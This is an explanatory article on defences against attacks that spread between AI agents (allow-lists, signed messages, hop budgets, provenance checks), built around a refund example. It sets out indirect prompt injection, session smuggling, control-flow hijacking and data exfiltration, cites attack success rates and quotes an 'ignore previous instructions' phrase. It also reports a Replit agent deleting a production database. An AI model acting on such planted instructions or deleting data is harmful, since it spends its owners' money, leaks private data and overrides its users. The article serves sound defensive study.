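# Limiting how attacks spread between AI agents: allow-lists, signed messages, hop budgets and provenance checks

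## Agents, messages and lateral movement

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, such as database queries, web searches or bank transfers. This ability to act separates it from a chatbot. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a holiday, for which a chatbot can write a travel plan, while an agent can check the weather, buy the tickets and book the hotel. Developers increasingly divide such work among several agents, each with its own speciality and tools, so the agents have to send one another messages.

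An attacker who gains control of one agent, sometimes with only a sentence in a document that the agent reads, can use its messages to steer the others. Four controls limit how far such an attack spreads: a list of which agents may contact which, signatures on messages, caps on how far and how often agents may pass work on, and a check of where an instruction came from before anything acts on it. All four come from older computer security practice, where programmers could usually keep a program's commands separate from the data it processes. Nobody can yet guarantee that separation in language models.

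### A refund handled by five agents

For example, a shop might handle refunds with five agents. The Coordinator receives requests from staff and hands out the work. It can call the other four: a Reader, which opens customer emails and web pages; a Records agent, which looks up orders; a Payments agent, which can send money; and a Mailer, which writes to customers. A manager has approved a refund of up to $200 on order 81 and asks the Coordinator to settle it. The amount due is $120.

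To process a refund, the Coordinator normally asks the Reader what the customer wants, gets a summary back, asks the Records agent what the shop owes, tells the Payments agent to pay the customer $120, and has the Mailer confirm the refund. But this customer's email contains a hidden instruction, perhaps in white text on a white background, to pay $900 to a different account. The Reader cannot move money, so the shop can lose the $900 only if the content of that instruction reaches the Payments agent. The obvious route is through the Coordinator, in the same kind of messages that a refund requires.

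A session is all the work that follows from the manager's request, across every agent it reaches. Each time an agent passes a message or a task to another agent, that is one hop. When the Coordinator tells the Payments agent to pay, it also passes on some of the manager's authority, which is called delegation. Asking the Reader for a summary delegates only permission to open one email, while asking the Payments agent for a refund delegates permission to spend the shop's money. That permission needs to cover only the $120 due, not the $200 the manager approved.

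### What the messages contain

Agents from different makers need a common format for these exchanges. Google released one such format, the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), in April 2025 and transferred it to the Linux Foundation that June. The Agentic AI Foundation now hosts it and reports that more than 150 organisations support it. In Google's definitions, the client agent makes a request and the remote agent answers it. Their unit of work is the task, which has its own identifier and moves through a set of stages. The agents exchange messages made up of one or more parts, each of which holds text, a file or structured data. In the refund example, the Coordinator is always the client. The Reader's summary would come back as text, and the order record as structured data.

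Each message also has a role, either "user" or "agent". A2A allows the client to be an agent itself, so a message with the role "user" may contain words that no person wrote or saw.

The client also has a limited view of the work. A2A groups the tasks of one conversation under a shared identifier, and version 1.0 lets a client list them, but according to the Agentic AI Foundation, the list includes only tasks the client is authorised to see. The protocol also doesn't describe what a remote agent calls inside its own process. A remote agent may have passed part of the work to agents the client has never dealt with, so a session can extend beyond the tasks that any one client can list.

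Agents also exchange data with people and with tools. Kong and colleagues divide communication into three stages: user to agent, agent to agent, and agent to environment. The last has its own standards, including Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, released in November 2024, which agents use to reach databases and other software. The $900 instruction enters from the environment in an email, passes between agents, and returns to the environment as a payment.

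### Instructions and data in one stream

A protocol can mark one part of a message as text and another as data, but the language model gets no such firm separation. Before each step, the agent's program assembles a prompt, a single run of text that contains the developer's standing instructions, the current task and whatever the agent has fetched or received. Software breaks the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the most probable next token. Nothing in that process sets instructions apart from data. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, made this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025.

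Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, planting text in content an agent reads to make the agent follow their instructions. In David C's example, a recruitment system asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. This is an indirect prompt injection because the candidate has no direct access to the system. The hidden line in the customer's email is also an indirect prompt injection.

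David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into, for example, a web form. Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's input to the database separately, so that it never treats the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent way to keep instructions separate from other text. Developers can train it to give its instructions priority, put markers around outside text, or look for signs of an attack. David C accepts that some of these measures make a successful attack less likely, but he warns against blocking known phrases, because an attacker can always reword them. He thinks prompt injection may never be fully preventable, and would rather designers focused on ordinary, predictable code that restricts what the system can do even when an injection succeeds.

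With several agents, the same difficulty arises at every hop. The Reader's summary enters the Coordinator's prompt as more tokens, next to the manager's request. If the summary includes a sentence about paying $900 to some account, the Coordinator's model can use little besides the sentence's wording and position to work out who wanted the payment.

### Lateral movement in ordinary networks

Network engineers faced a version of this problem long before language-model agents existed. They distinguish north-south traffic, which crosses the outer edge of a system, from east-west traffic, which runs between components inside it. Classic defences such as firewalls monitor the edge. But the *Guide to a Secure Enterprise Network Landscape* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), put east-west traffic at over 75 percent of the total, because companies had broken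 large applications into many small services that call one another. Security teams could see little of this traffic, so an intruder already inside could go unnoticed for days or even months. The refund is similar in that one email comes in from outside, and the five agents then exchange at least eight messages among themselves, four requests and four replies.

Lateral movement is an attacker's progress from one compromised component to others inside the same system. MITRE, an American non-profit that keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes intruders who explore a network and move through several machines and accounts to reach their target. They may install their own remote-access tools or log in with legitimate credentials, which can be harder to spot. Internal spearphishing is the catalogue entry closest to the agents' case. The attacker takes over one employee's account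 and writes to colleagues from it, counting on their trust in a familiar sender. The Coordinator is in the same position as those colleagues when it receives messages from a Reader under the customer's influence, although the customer needed no password and installed nothing on the shop's machines.

Microsegmentation, a network security technique for limiting lateral movement, splits a network into small zones and checks the traffic that enters or leaves each one. A traditional data centre may put all its servers in a single zone, where any compromised machine in the organisation can try to reach all of them. *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025), a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes an approach in which a server can communicate only with the servers it needs for its job. CISA advises designers to work out how an adversary could get round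 the zones, and at least to monitor any route they cannot close.

This is part of a wider principle called zero trust, which holds that no component should be trusted because of its location. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020) ask organisations to assume that an attacker is already present and to decide on each access request separately, granting only what the task requires. They compare a trusted zone to an airport terminal, where everyone in the boarding area has passed one security check and counts as trusted, whatever they do there. The checkpoint cannot apply any further rule to people who have already passed it. They therefore want the trusted area to be as small as possible, with the checks close to whatever needs protection, which in the shop is the payment tool.

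Microsoft's training unit for developers, *Prevent lateral movement in agent networks*, applies both ideas to agents. In its fictional example, a company reviews code with an orchestrator that calls a security scanner, a style checker and a syntax analyser. These three agents have no business reason to call one another, so the network blocks connections between them, and certificates at both ends of each permitted connection prove the identity of both programs. An attacker who takes over the scanner therefore cannot connect directly to the style checker. The same layout would stop the Reader from contacting the Payments agent directly, but it would still allow the route through the Coordinator, because the legitimate refund needs it.

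### The confused deputy

The weakness on that remaining route has long been called the confused deputy problem. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, which translated users' source code into runnable programs, had permission to write files in its own directory because it kept usage statistics there. It also let users name a file to receive debugging output. One user entered the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the company lost its billing information.

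A confused deputy is a program that mistakenly uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it. Hardy traced the confusion to the compiler having two sources of authority that it could not keep apart, the permission that came with its directory and the permission of the user who ran it. His solution was the capability, a reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would write its statistics with the capability that the company had given it, and the debugging output with one that the user supplied. A user with no right to the billing file could not supply a capability for it. Hardy also asked readers to show, as an exercise, that access lists do not solve the problem. This should concern anyone who plans to rely on an allow-list alone, because the compiler had permission to write where it did.

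The Payments agent is a deputy in this sense. It is allowed to send money, and the customer is not. If the Coordinator relays the $900 instruction, the Payments agent sends the money on the shop's authority because the customer asked for it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. Programmers could fix the compiler by separating its two authorities, but a model receives the manager's words and the customer's in the same stream.

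He does find one simple rule attractive, which is that while a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of a discussion on X between Baibhav Bista and Simon Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection". It barely restricts the Reader, since summarising an email takes no special privilege. It is harder to apply to the Coordinator, which has to read the Reader's summary and then order a payment. Customers have no right to order payments, so a strict version of the rule would block the $120 payment as well as the $900 one. If the shop wants the Coordinator to do both jobs, it needs to track which instruction came from whom.

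### Where the four controls sit

Suppose the Coordinator now sends a payment order to the Payments agent. Before delivery, a program between the two checks the allow-list, which lists the permitted pairs of senders and receivers, and refuses the message if this pair isn't on it. On arrival, the receiving side checks the signature, a value computed with the sender's secret key, to confirm who signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. At every hop and every call, a counter compares the session's totals with its hop budget, the most hops allowed in a chain, and its transaction budget, the maximum number or total cost of calls and actions. Just before the money moves, a tool gate, which is ordinary code in front of the payment tool, checks the order's provenance, the record of where the instruction came from and what it passed through.

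## How an attack passes from one agent to the next

An attack like the one in the customer's email goes through four stages. At entry, an agent reads content that the attacker wrote. The agent then relays the attacker's instruction to another agent as a summary, a question or a task. The instruction gains authority when it reaches an agent that has permission to do what the attacker can't and treats the instruction as part of its job. In the last stage, action, that agent uses a tool that changes something outside the conversation, such as a bank balance.

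An attack on a single agent doesn't have to pass through another agent, because the same agent reads the content and holds the tools. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives an example based on EchoLeak, an exploit against Microsoft's Copilot assistant. An attacker emails an organisation and hides an instruction in the thread. When an employee asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot uses the employee's permissions to send the attacker the whole conversation and earlier attachments. The shop divides the work among several agents, so an attacker there depends on the Reader's report to the Coordinator.

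### The $900 instruction, stage by stage

When the Reader opens the customer's email, the hidden line enters its prompt along with the visible complaint. If the Reader's model ignores the line or reports it as suspicious, the attack ends there. The attack can continue if the model mistakes the line for part of the customer's request.

The Reader then relays the attack by writing in its summary to the Coordinator that the customer wants a $900 refund paid into a new account. The white text and any commanding tone are gone, and the Coordinator receives an ordinary sentence that answers its question.

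Next, the Coordinator writes the payment order. Until now, the $900 was only a customer's request. But the Payments agent follows the Coordinator's instructions, and this one comes in a session that a manager started, about an order number that the manager named. The Coordinator has attached the manager's authority to the customer's figure, much as Hardy's compiler applied its own file permissions to a name that a user had typed. The Coordinator also has the Records agent's figure of $120, and a good model may well notice the mismatch, but nothing forces it to.

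Finally, the Payments agent calls the payment tool, and the $900 leaves the shop's account. The Mailer writes to the customer to confirm the refund, as it does for any refund.

### Forged messages and steered agents

An outsider might try to skip the first stages by attacking the messages directly. They could pose as the Coordinator and send the Payments agent an order, alter a real order on its way, or replay an old one, meaning resend a valid order so that the agent acts on it twice. The customer in the refund example instead gets a legitimate agent to write the harmful message.

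The outsider's methods are the main subject of Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, or ASI07, a category in the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (OWASP, 2025). The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its lists of software risks, published the list in December 2025 after work with more than 100 experts. Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, defines ASI07 in his slides as a lack of encryption, authentication or "semantic validation" in the exchanges between agents, which lets attackers tamper with messages, replay them or manipulate the agents' goals. In his example, an attacker copies the description that a real agent publishes about itself and registers a fake agent under it. Other agents accept the fake agent and send it coordination messages, which lets the attacker read or change privileged instructions.

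Authentication and signatures work well against a fake agent but much less well against a real agent that someone has steered. The phrase "semantic validation" extends ASI07 to this case, since it means checking whether a message makes sense as well as who sent it, but most of the category's description concerns forgery. The steered agent fits better under the list's first entry, Agent Goal Hijack, where Sotiropoulos includes output from other agents among the places attackers hide new goals.

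Three of the four controls would not stop the Coordinator's $900 order, because the sender is genuine. The allow-list has to let the Coordinator contact the Payments agent, or no refund could go out. The signature is valid because the Coordinator wrote the order and nobody altered it. The payment takes no more hops than an honest one, so it stays within the hop budget. A cap on the session's spending would stop the $900 if the shop had set it low enough, but an attacker could stay under the cap by stealing less. Only the provenance check addresses the fault, which is that the amount and the account came from a customer's email, and it can do so only if the record of their origin survived the Reader's rewriting.

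### Instructions that copy themselves or change the route

Research on this kind of spread began with self-replicating text. Lee and Tiwari's *Prompt Infection* (2024) introduced attacks in which a malicious prompt passes from one language model to another. The prompt contains two instructions, one to do the harm and one to repeat the prompt in whatever the agent writes next, so each agent that reads it passes it on. Lee and Tiwari examined decentralised systems, in which no agent is in charge. In *OMNI-LEAK* (2026), Naik, Culligan and colleagues think a similar infection could plausibly work where a central agent assigns the tasks, if the attacker accounts for the hierarchy.

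Self-copying helps an attacker reach as many agents as possible, but the customer needs to reach only one, and may be able to do that by influencing what the central agent does next. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov demonstrated this kind of attack, known as control-flow hijacking, in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (2025). The attacker's content leads the central agent to send work to the wrong agent or misuse a tool, and the system ends up running the attacker's code. In the refund example, a summary could similarly get the Coordinator to call the Payments agent when the manager had only asked what the customer wanted.

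### OMNI-LEAK

Naik and colleagues tested whether such attacks still work when the system has sensible access controls, which much of the earlier research had left out. They built an office assistant with an orchestrator, a central agent like the shop's Coordinator, and two agents under it. The SQL agent turned questions about employees into database queries, and the Notification agent could send emails. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. When the user lacked the right privileges, the SQL agent could not open the private table or learn that it existed.

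An attacker without those privileges therefore cannot get the numbers by asking for them, so the attacker plants an instruction in a text field of the public table and waits for somebody with more rights. When a privileged employee asks a harmless question, such as which department Mark works in, the SQL agent may read the planted text, fetch the social security numbers and tell the orchestrator to send them to a certain email address. The orchestrator passes the request to the Notification agent, which sends them. Every database access is legitimate because the session belongs to a user who may see the data. In the same way, the shop's customer waits for a manager to approve a refund.

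Naik and colleagues don't specify how the text gets into the database. They mention that it could, for example, come from a customer complaint that the company's software files automatically, which would be similar to the refund case.

Naik and colleagues tested five models, using the same model for all the agents in each run. They wrote ten attacks, each in two versions, one for an attacker who knows the database's layout and one for an attacker who doesn't. They ran every combination of these with five ordinary questions and three database sizes ten times, for 3,000 runs per model. A run counted as a success only if the correct data arrived at the attacker's address. The table shows how many questions employees would ask, on average, for each successful theft, which they calculated by dividing the number of runs by the number of successes and rounding up. The ranges cover the three database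 sizes.

| Model | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker doesn't know the layout |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4 to 6 | 7 to 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 17 | 14 to 20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 23 | 34 to 56 |
| o4-mini | 500 with the smallest database, otherwise no success | no success |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | no success | no success |

Hiding the layout helped somewhat, most clearly with GPT-4.1, but it did not protect any of the three weakest models. Database size made no consistent difference.

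Even at a rate of one in 500, the risk adds up, because the planted text stays in the database and every new question is another chance for the attack to succeed. Naik and colleagues estimate that at that rate a company of 100 people could leak its data within five days, which works out to one question per person per day. If each question is an independent trial, the chance of at least one theft in 500 questions is 1 − (499/500)^500, or about 63 percent.

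The attacks also disrupted ordinary work. With the medium database, GPT-4.1 answered 98 percent of the employees' questions correctly without an attack and about 64 percent during one. Staff might notice something wrong before any data leaves, but they could just as easily blame an unreliable assistant.

### Where a stronger model helps

A shop with a limited budget might use its best model for the Coordinator, which makes the decisions, and a cheap one for the Reader. Naik and colleagues tested this arrangement with their most and least resistant models. When Claude Sonnet 4 ran the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the agents below it, a theft took between 6 and 16 questions, hardly better than when GPT-4.1 mini ran every agent. When they swapped the two models, the attack failed in four of the six test conditions and took 84 and 250 questions in the other two.

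The reason is that GPT-4.1 mini, as the SQL agent, paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 often recognised these injections as suspicious when it read them directly, but as the orchestrator it saw only the paraphrase. The test covered one pair of models, so it can't settle how every system should divide its budget. But it suggests that the shop should worry more about the Reader than the Reader's lack of power would imply, and that a filter that checks the Coordinator's incoming messages for suspicious wording may miss the attack.

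No attack in the table succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4, but that result also depended on the task. In a further test, Naik and colleagues removed the Notification agent and changed the attacker's aim to copying the private data into the public table. Claude Sonnet 4 never copied the data when the SQL agent worked alone. When an orchestrator directed the SQL agent, the attack succeeded once in every 78, 450 or 500 questions, depending on the size of the database. Naik and colleagues hypothesize that training had taught the model to distrust requests to email data to a strange address, which this version of the attack doesn't involve.

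The attacker had the same aim with and without the orchestrator, which makes the comparison useful. GPT-4.1 also became easier to attack with an orchestrator, with one success every 42 to 63 questions instead of every 167 to 250. Gemini 2.5 Flash became slightly harder to attack. So a developer who tests each agent separately and finds it safe still doesn't know how safe the agents are together.

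All five models date from 2025, and newer ones may resist these attacks better. The test was also mild, because it used ten attacks written in advance, while a real attacker could keep rewriting the text until something worked. The point about layout seems likely to last. The SQL agent and the Notification agent had no information about each other, yet the attack passed from one to the other through the orchestrator, and the same route remains open in the shop.

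### Agent session smuggling

In the refund and OMNI-LEAK attacks, the attacker writes a text once and hopes that it works. An attacker who controls an agent can instead hold a conversation with the target. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, described such an attack in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. It works because A2A lets a client agent and a remote agent exchange several messages about one task while both keep track of the earlier ones.

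The client sends a normal request. Before answering, the malicious remote agent sends further messages, perhaps questions about the task, and the client responds to them. The remote agent then delivers the answer to the original request. The user usually sees only this final result, which may be perfectly good.

Unit 42 built two test cases, with a financial assistant as the client and a research assistant as the malicious remote agent. In both, the user asked the financial assistant for news, and it passed the request to the research assistant. In the first case, the research assistant replied with a series of harmless-looking clarification questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually revealed its system instructions, its tools and how to call them, and the user's earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. The financial assistant's log contained 17 entries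 between the request for news and the final answer, all part of the smuggled exchange.

In the second case, the research assistant got the financial assistant to buy ten shares that the user had not asked for. The attacker had to know that the financial assistant had a tool for buying shares, and could learn this from public information or by carrying out the first attack. The user would have received the expected news summary and, in a typical chat interface, seen no sign of the purchase.

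Unit 42's demonstrations show that the attack is possible, but Unit 42 gave no success rates, so the results can't be compared with OMNI-LEAK's figures. The financial assistant started the conversation, and the research assistant attacked it through its replies. Designers are most likely to overlook influence in this direction, from the agent that replies to the agent that started the conversation. A rule about who may open a conversation would not have stopped the attack.

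According to Unit 42, the technique does not depend on a flaw in A2A, and any protocol that retains earlier messages could carry it. Unit 42 considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents, as in the shop. The risk would rise if the shop used a Reader from an outside company. While summarising an email, that Reader could ask the Coordinator what refund limit the manager had set, then put a figure just below it in the summary.

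Unit 42 recommends that agents present signed agent cards, which describe an agent's identity and abilities, before they start working together. It acknowledges that this stops impersonation but can't prevent someone from subverting a trusted agent. It also proposes context grounding, in which the client records what the user originally asked for and ends the session if the remote agent's messages stray too far from it. This should work well against a share purchase in the middle of a request for news, but much less well against the $900 instruction, because a message about a refund amount is on topic.

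### Moving from one protocol to another

Most systems use more than one protocol, and an attack can move between them. The preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (May 2026) uses that term for attacks that enter through one protocol and use the trust between protocols to reach abilities that only another one offers. It argues that each protocol's designers assumed it would operate alone. If a system uses both the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and A2A, neither protocol's rules would cover how the two interact.

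The preprint presents three scenarios. In one, an attacker who gets in through a tool connection gains privileges over other agents, because those agents trust whatever the compromised agent delegates to them. In another, which runs the opposite way, a malicious agent impersonates a legitimate one to introduce new tool abilities. The third is a chain of prompt injections, in which text that arrives through one protocol affects what an agent does through another. The refund could be an example of the third. If the shop's agents use MCP for their tools, the hidden line arrives over MCP when the Reader opens the email, passes to the Coordinator and the Payments agent over A2A, and causes a payment over MCP.

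Whether this is a new class of attack is debatable. The chain of injections is ordinary prompt injection that crosses a boundary between protocols, and that boundary isn't visible to the language model. The impersonator scenario is largely the forgery that OWASP already lists under ASI07. The name is more useful as a warning about where to put the checks. If the shop verified every A2A message but didn't check its MCP connections, it would confirm that the Reader had sent the summary but learn nothing about the email behind it.

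### Demonstrations and real attacks

Naik and colleagues and Unit 42 attacked systems they had built themselves, and neither group reported a victim. Unit 42 had not seen session smuggling in real use, but it considered the attack realistic because an attacker only needs to get the victim's agent to connect to a malicious one. Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks, sells products against such threats, so its assessment of the danger deserves a little caution, though both test cases come with logs.

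OWASP is more confident about these attacks than the evidence it offers supports. In the post that launched the list, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) write that forged messages between agents "misdirected entire clusters", and that the ten risks are not theoretical. They attach a named case to six of the ten categories. These cases include EchoLeak and an agent at the software company Replit that, by Sotiropoulos's account, deleted a production database without any attacker involved. They name no case for ASI07 or for Cascading Failures, the category for errors that spread from agent to agent. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was real and involved many agents. But the evaluation group METR reported that August that the agents were OpenAI's own and coordinated among themselves during a security test.

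## Choosing which agents may contact which

An allow-list can be drawn as a directed graph. Each agent is a point, and an arrow from one agent to another means the first may send messages to the second. Messages in the other direction need their own arrow. Because messages are refused by default, the shop's designers only have to draw the arrows that a refund needs. With a block-list, which names only the forbidden pairs, they would have to think of every dangerous pair in advance and look for new ones each time they added an agent.

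An arrow in this graph only lets one agent send messages to another. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the graph separate from the rules on who can approve an action and who can use a tool, so an arrow gives an agent neither approval authority nor tool access. On this view, the Coordinator's arrow to the Payments agent shouldn't authorise any particular payment, but in practice it does if the Payments agent obeys every message it receives.

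### What an entry can specify

An allow-list entry must name at least a sender and a receiver. A more careful entry also states which of them may start contact, what type of message they may send, for what task, and until when. For example, the shop's entry for the Reader might allow the Coordinator to start contact and ask for a summary of one email about the order the manager named. It might also allow the Reader one text reply to each request, and expire at the end of the year.

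The entry lets only the Coordinator start contact, so a hijacked Reader can't send it an unprompted message in the middle of another refund. The one-reply limit would have stopped Unit 42's research assistant, which sent a series of questions before its answer, but it would also stop a Reader from sensibly asking which of two emails the Coordinator meant. The expiry date forces someone to review the entry.

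A program can easily check a sender, a receiver or a date against the allow-list. Checking the permitted task is harder, because no ordinary program can reliably tell whether a paragraph of English is about refunds. Each message therefore needs a fixed label, such as "summarise email", that the program can compare with the list, and the receiving side must restrict the agent to the task named in the label.

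### Counting the routes in the refund

Without an allow-list, each of the five agents can contact the other four, which gives 5 × 4 = 20 directed paths. If only the Coordinator may start contact, only its four paths to the other agents remain. On paper, this removes 80 percent of the paths and prevents the Reader from contacting the Payments agent.

But the Reader still replies to the Coordinator, and those replies form an influence path, which is any route by which text from one agent can reach another's model. There are 8 direct influence paths, 4 out and 4 back. The Reader can reach the Payments agent in two hops, by replying to the Coordinator, which then sends the Payments agent an order.

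The four outer agents form 4 × 3 = 12 ordered pairs, and in each pair the first agent can reach the second through the Coordinator in two hops. Adding the 8 direct paths gives all 20 of the original pairs, so the list has only lengthened some of the routes. This still helps, because the attacker's text must now work after the Coordinator rewrites it, and the shop can see everything that passes between the outer agents by watching the Coordinator's traffic. The drawback is that whoever controls the Coordinator can contact all four directly.

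Working products have the same return path. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication*, part of the documentation for a system that runs AI agents, describes allow-lists that limit which agents another agent may start. Each parent sees reports only from its direct children and combines their results before reporting to its own parent. This keeps distant agents from addressing one another, but parents can still pass a planted sentence upward, rewording it at each level.

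### Cutting the route from the Reader to the Payments agent

The shop could add a sixth agent, an Intake coordinator, and let only that agent contact the Reader. With no arrow between the Intake coordinator and the main Coordinator, the graph splits into two parts, one with 2 influence paths and one with 6. The manager reads the summary, decides on a refund, and starts a separate session that names order 81. The Coordinator gets the $120 figure from the Records agent, and the Payments agent sends that amount to the card the customer originally used. The sentence about $900 can reach the Payments agent only if the manager types it in.

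This means a person must attend to every refund, which is much of the work the shop wanted to automate. A customer who legitimately asks for payment to another account because their card has closed now needs manual help. Letting the Intake coordinator forward its summary to the Coordinator would restore the old route with one more hop, though the shop will be tempted to do it.

The division also has to depend on where each agent's text comes from, which may not be clear from the agent's job title. In OMNI-LEAK, the attacker planted the instruction in a database. If the shop's order records include a delivery note that the customer typed, the Records agent can pass an injection to the Coordinator just as the Reader could.

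A smaller change keeps all five agents but limits the Reader's reply to fixed fields. It could return an order number and one of four request types: refund, replacement, complaint or other. Ordinary code rejects any reply that doesn't fit. The hidden instruction can't get through as a sentence, and no field accepts an account number. An attacker could still make the Reader report a replacement request as a refund, or give the number of a more expensive order, so the code should also compare the order number with the one the manager named.

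The choice of fields matters more than fixing them in advance. If the shop adds an "amount requested" field, 900 passes because it is a valid number. If it adds "other comments", free text can reach the Coordinator again. Without a comments field, a customer's request for half the money back and half as a gift card can't reach the Coordinator, so unusual requests are marked "other" and wait for a person. This looks like a good tradeoff for a shop with many similar refunds, but it would suit a research assistant badly, because the useful part of its answer is the free text.

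### Experiments on the shape of the network

If some graph shapes resist attack better than others, a designer could write the allow-list to produce one of them. The shop's graph is a star, with one agent in the middle. In a chain, each agent passes work to the next. In a mesh, agents contact one another without a central coordinator, and in a complete graph, every agent is linked to every other. Several groups have compared these shapes and disagree on which is safest.

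Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, gave harmful tasks to systems that used a web browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. They divided the tools among four specialist agents and varied how the specialists communicated. The table shows the percentage of these tasks that the systems completed using GPT-4o.

| Arrangement | Browser (100 tasks) | Code (160 tasks) | Desktop (44 tasks) |
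|---|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the worst arrangement for browser tasks but the best of the three multi-agent arrangements elsewhere. Hagag and colleagues attribute this to how much of the task each agent can see. In the browser star, the specialists received single instructions, such as a click, that looked harmless on their own. The mesh agents saw the whole goal, and the system refused 78 percent of the harmful tasks at the planning stage, against 45 percent for the star. In the coding chain, work passed from design to code to review to test, as in a software team, so a harmful request probably looked like an ordinary specification by the time it reached the later agents. The chain refused only 8 percent of tasks during planning.

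More useful arrangements could also be less safe. When Hagag and colleagues split the browser tools between two specialists, the star completed 38 percent of harmful tasks, nearly four times the single agent's rate, while its success on ordinary tasks rose from 92.9 to 95.2 percent. A developer who tested only for usefulness would have called this an improvement. The browser mesh had the lowest rate of harm but completed only 81 percent of ordinary tasks.

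Some differences in the table are small. On the desktop, the star and mesh differ by two tasks. The star also has a fifth agent, the orchestrator, which the chain and mesh lack. The model mattered at least as much as the shape. With GPT-5.4, no shape completed more than 3 percent of the harmful tasks in the browser or in code. With Llama 70B in the browser, the mesh did marginally worst, completing 36 percent, while the chain completed 26 percent, about the same as a single agent.

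Hagag and colleagues tested only a malicious user (in the shop example, a crooked manager), not an injected or compromised agent. Their result is still relevant to the refund, because the Payments agent is a specialist that sees only part of the task, and an order to pay $900 looks ordinary if the order is all it sees.

Research on compromised agents has mostly used a simpler task, in which agents answer the same question and revise their answers after reading one another's. *NetSafe* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran six agents this way for ten rounds, mainly with GPT-4o-mini. One agent was an attacker that argued for wrong answers. On 153 true-or-false facts, the honest agents' accuracy fell from 95.0 to 66.8 percent in the star network, but only from 93.5 to 84.2 percent in the chain. The chain also did best and the star worst on common-sense questions. On mathematics, all five network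 shapes finished within three percentage points of one another, with the complete graph slightly ahead.

Yu and colleagues conclude that less connected networks are safer. I don't think their numbers fully support this, since the complete graph has the most links and still did better than the star on all three sets of questions. The attacker's position is a more likely explanation. Their published efficiency and centrality values fit a chain with the attacker at one end, linked to one neighbour, and a star with the attacker at the hub, linked to everyone. The values also imply that their star, unlike the shop's, had extra links between neighbouring outer agents.

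Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026), in *Corrupting Ties*, found nearly the opposite. Their five agents, running on Qwen and Gemma models, made predictions about people, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000. At chosen points the researchers replaced an agent's answer with a sexist one and counted how many later decisions changed. Decisions changed most in chains and cycles and least in complete and mesh networks. With Qwen3-8B, a biased answer from the first agent in the chain changed about 25 percent of the second agent's decisions. In the complete graph, the overall rate reached only 12 percent even when the researchers replaced the answers of four of the five agents.

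The two experiments used different kinds of chain. In Chataigner and colleagues' chain, work passed along once and each agent saw only the previous agent's answer, so nothing contradicted a bad answer. In the better-connected networks, honest answers usually outnumbered a bad one. Yu and colleagues' agents all answered for themselves first, and those far from the attacker mostly kept their answers, which raised the chain's average. Their attacker also repeated its claim every round, whereas Chataigner and colleagues replaced answers in only one round.

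Chataigner and colleagues varied the position of biased agents within a star. A biased answer from the central agent changed about 27 percent of the outer agents' decisions with Qwen3-8B, while biased answers from one, two or three outer agents barely affected the central agent's decisions. The second finding may not apply to the shop's Reader, even though it is an outer agent. In the experiment, the central agent had other agents' opinions on the same question, but in the shop only the Reader opens the email, so the other agents can't contradict what it reports about the customer's wishes.

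None of this gives the shop a safe layout to copy. *SoK* (2026), a survey of multi-agent security, says the same architecture can raise or lower risk depending on the models, roles and protocols, and Zhu and colleagues found no large effect from the route alone when they held the final message fixed. More usefully, the survey recommends asking what authority an attacker can reach through each agent, as well as which agents the attacker can reach. The shop would do this by starting from the Reader and following the arrows to every tool that can do damage. They lead to the payment tool and, through the Mailer, to outgoing email, the channel OMNI-LEAK's attacker used to steal data. The Records agent matters less as a destination if it can only look things up.

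### Cutting links during a session

A system can also shorten its allow-list while the agents work. *G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a graph neural network, a model that takes a network's links into account, to detect compromised agents from what they write. After each round of conversation, the model flags suspected agents, and the system removes their outgoing links before the next round.

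Wang and colleagues tested chains, trees, stars and random networks with five models and measured the share of agents that gave wrong or malicious answers. On common-sense questions with an attacker present, this share ended higher in the star than in the chain for all five models, which agrees with Yu and colleagues. With DeepSeek-V3, the share in the star rose from about 25 percent to 74 percent after three rounds without the defence, but only to 29 percent with it, so the defence stopped most of the spread.

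It worked less well against attacks through tools. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a larger share of agents behaved maliciously with the defence than without it in all four shapes, for example 25 percent against 17 percent in the star. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can act only after the attacker has compromised some agents. In the shop, a bad summary might lead to a payment before the first round of checks.

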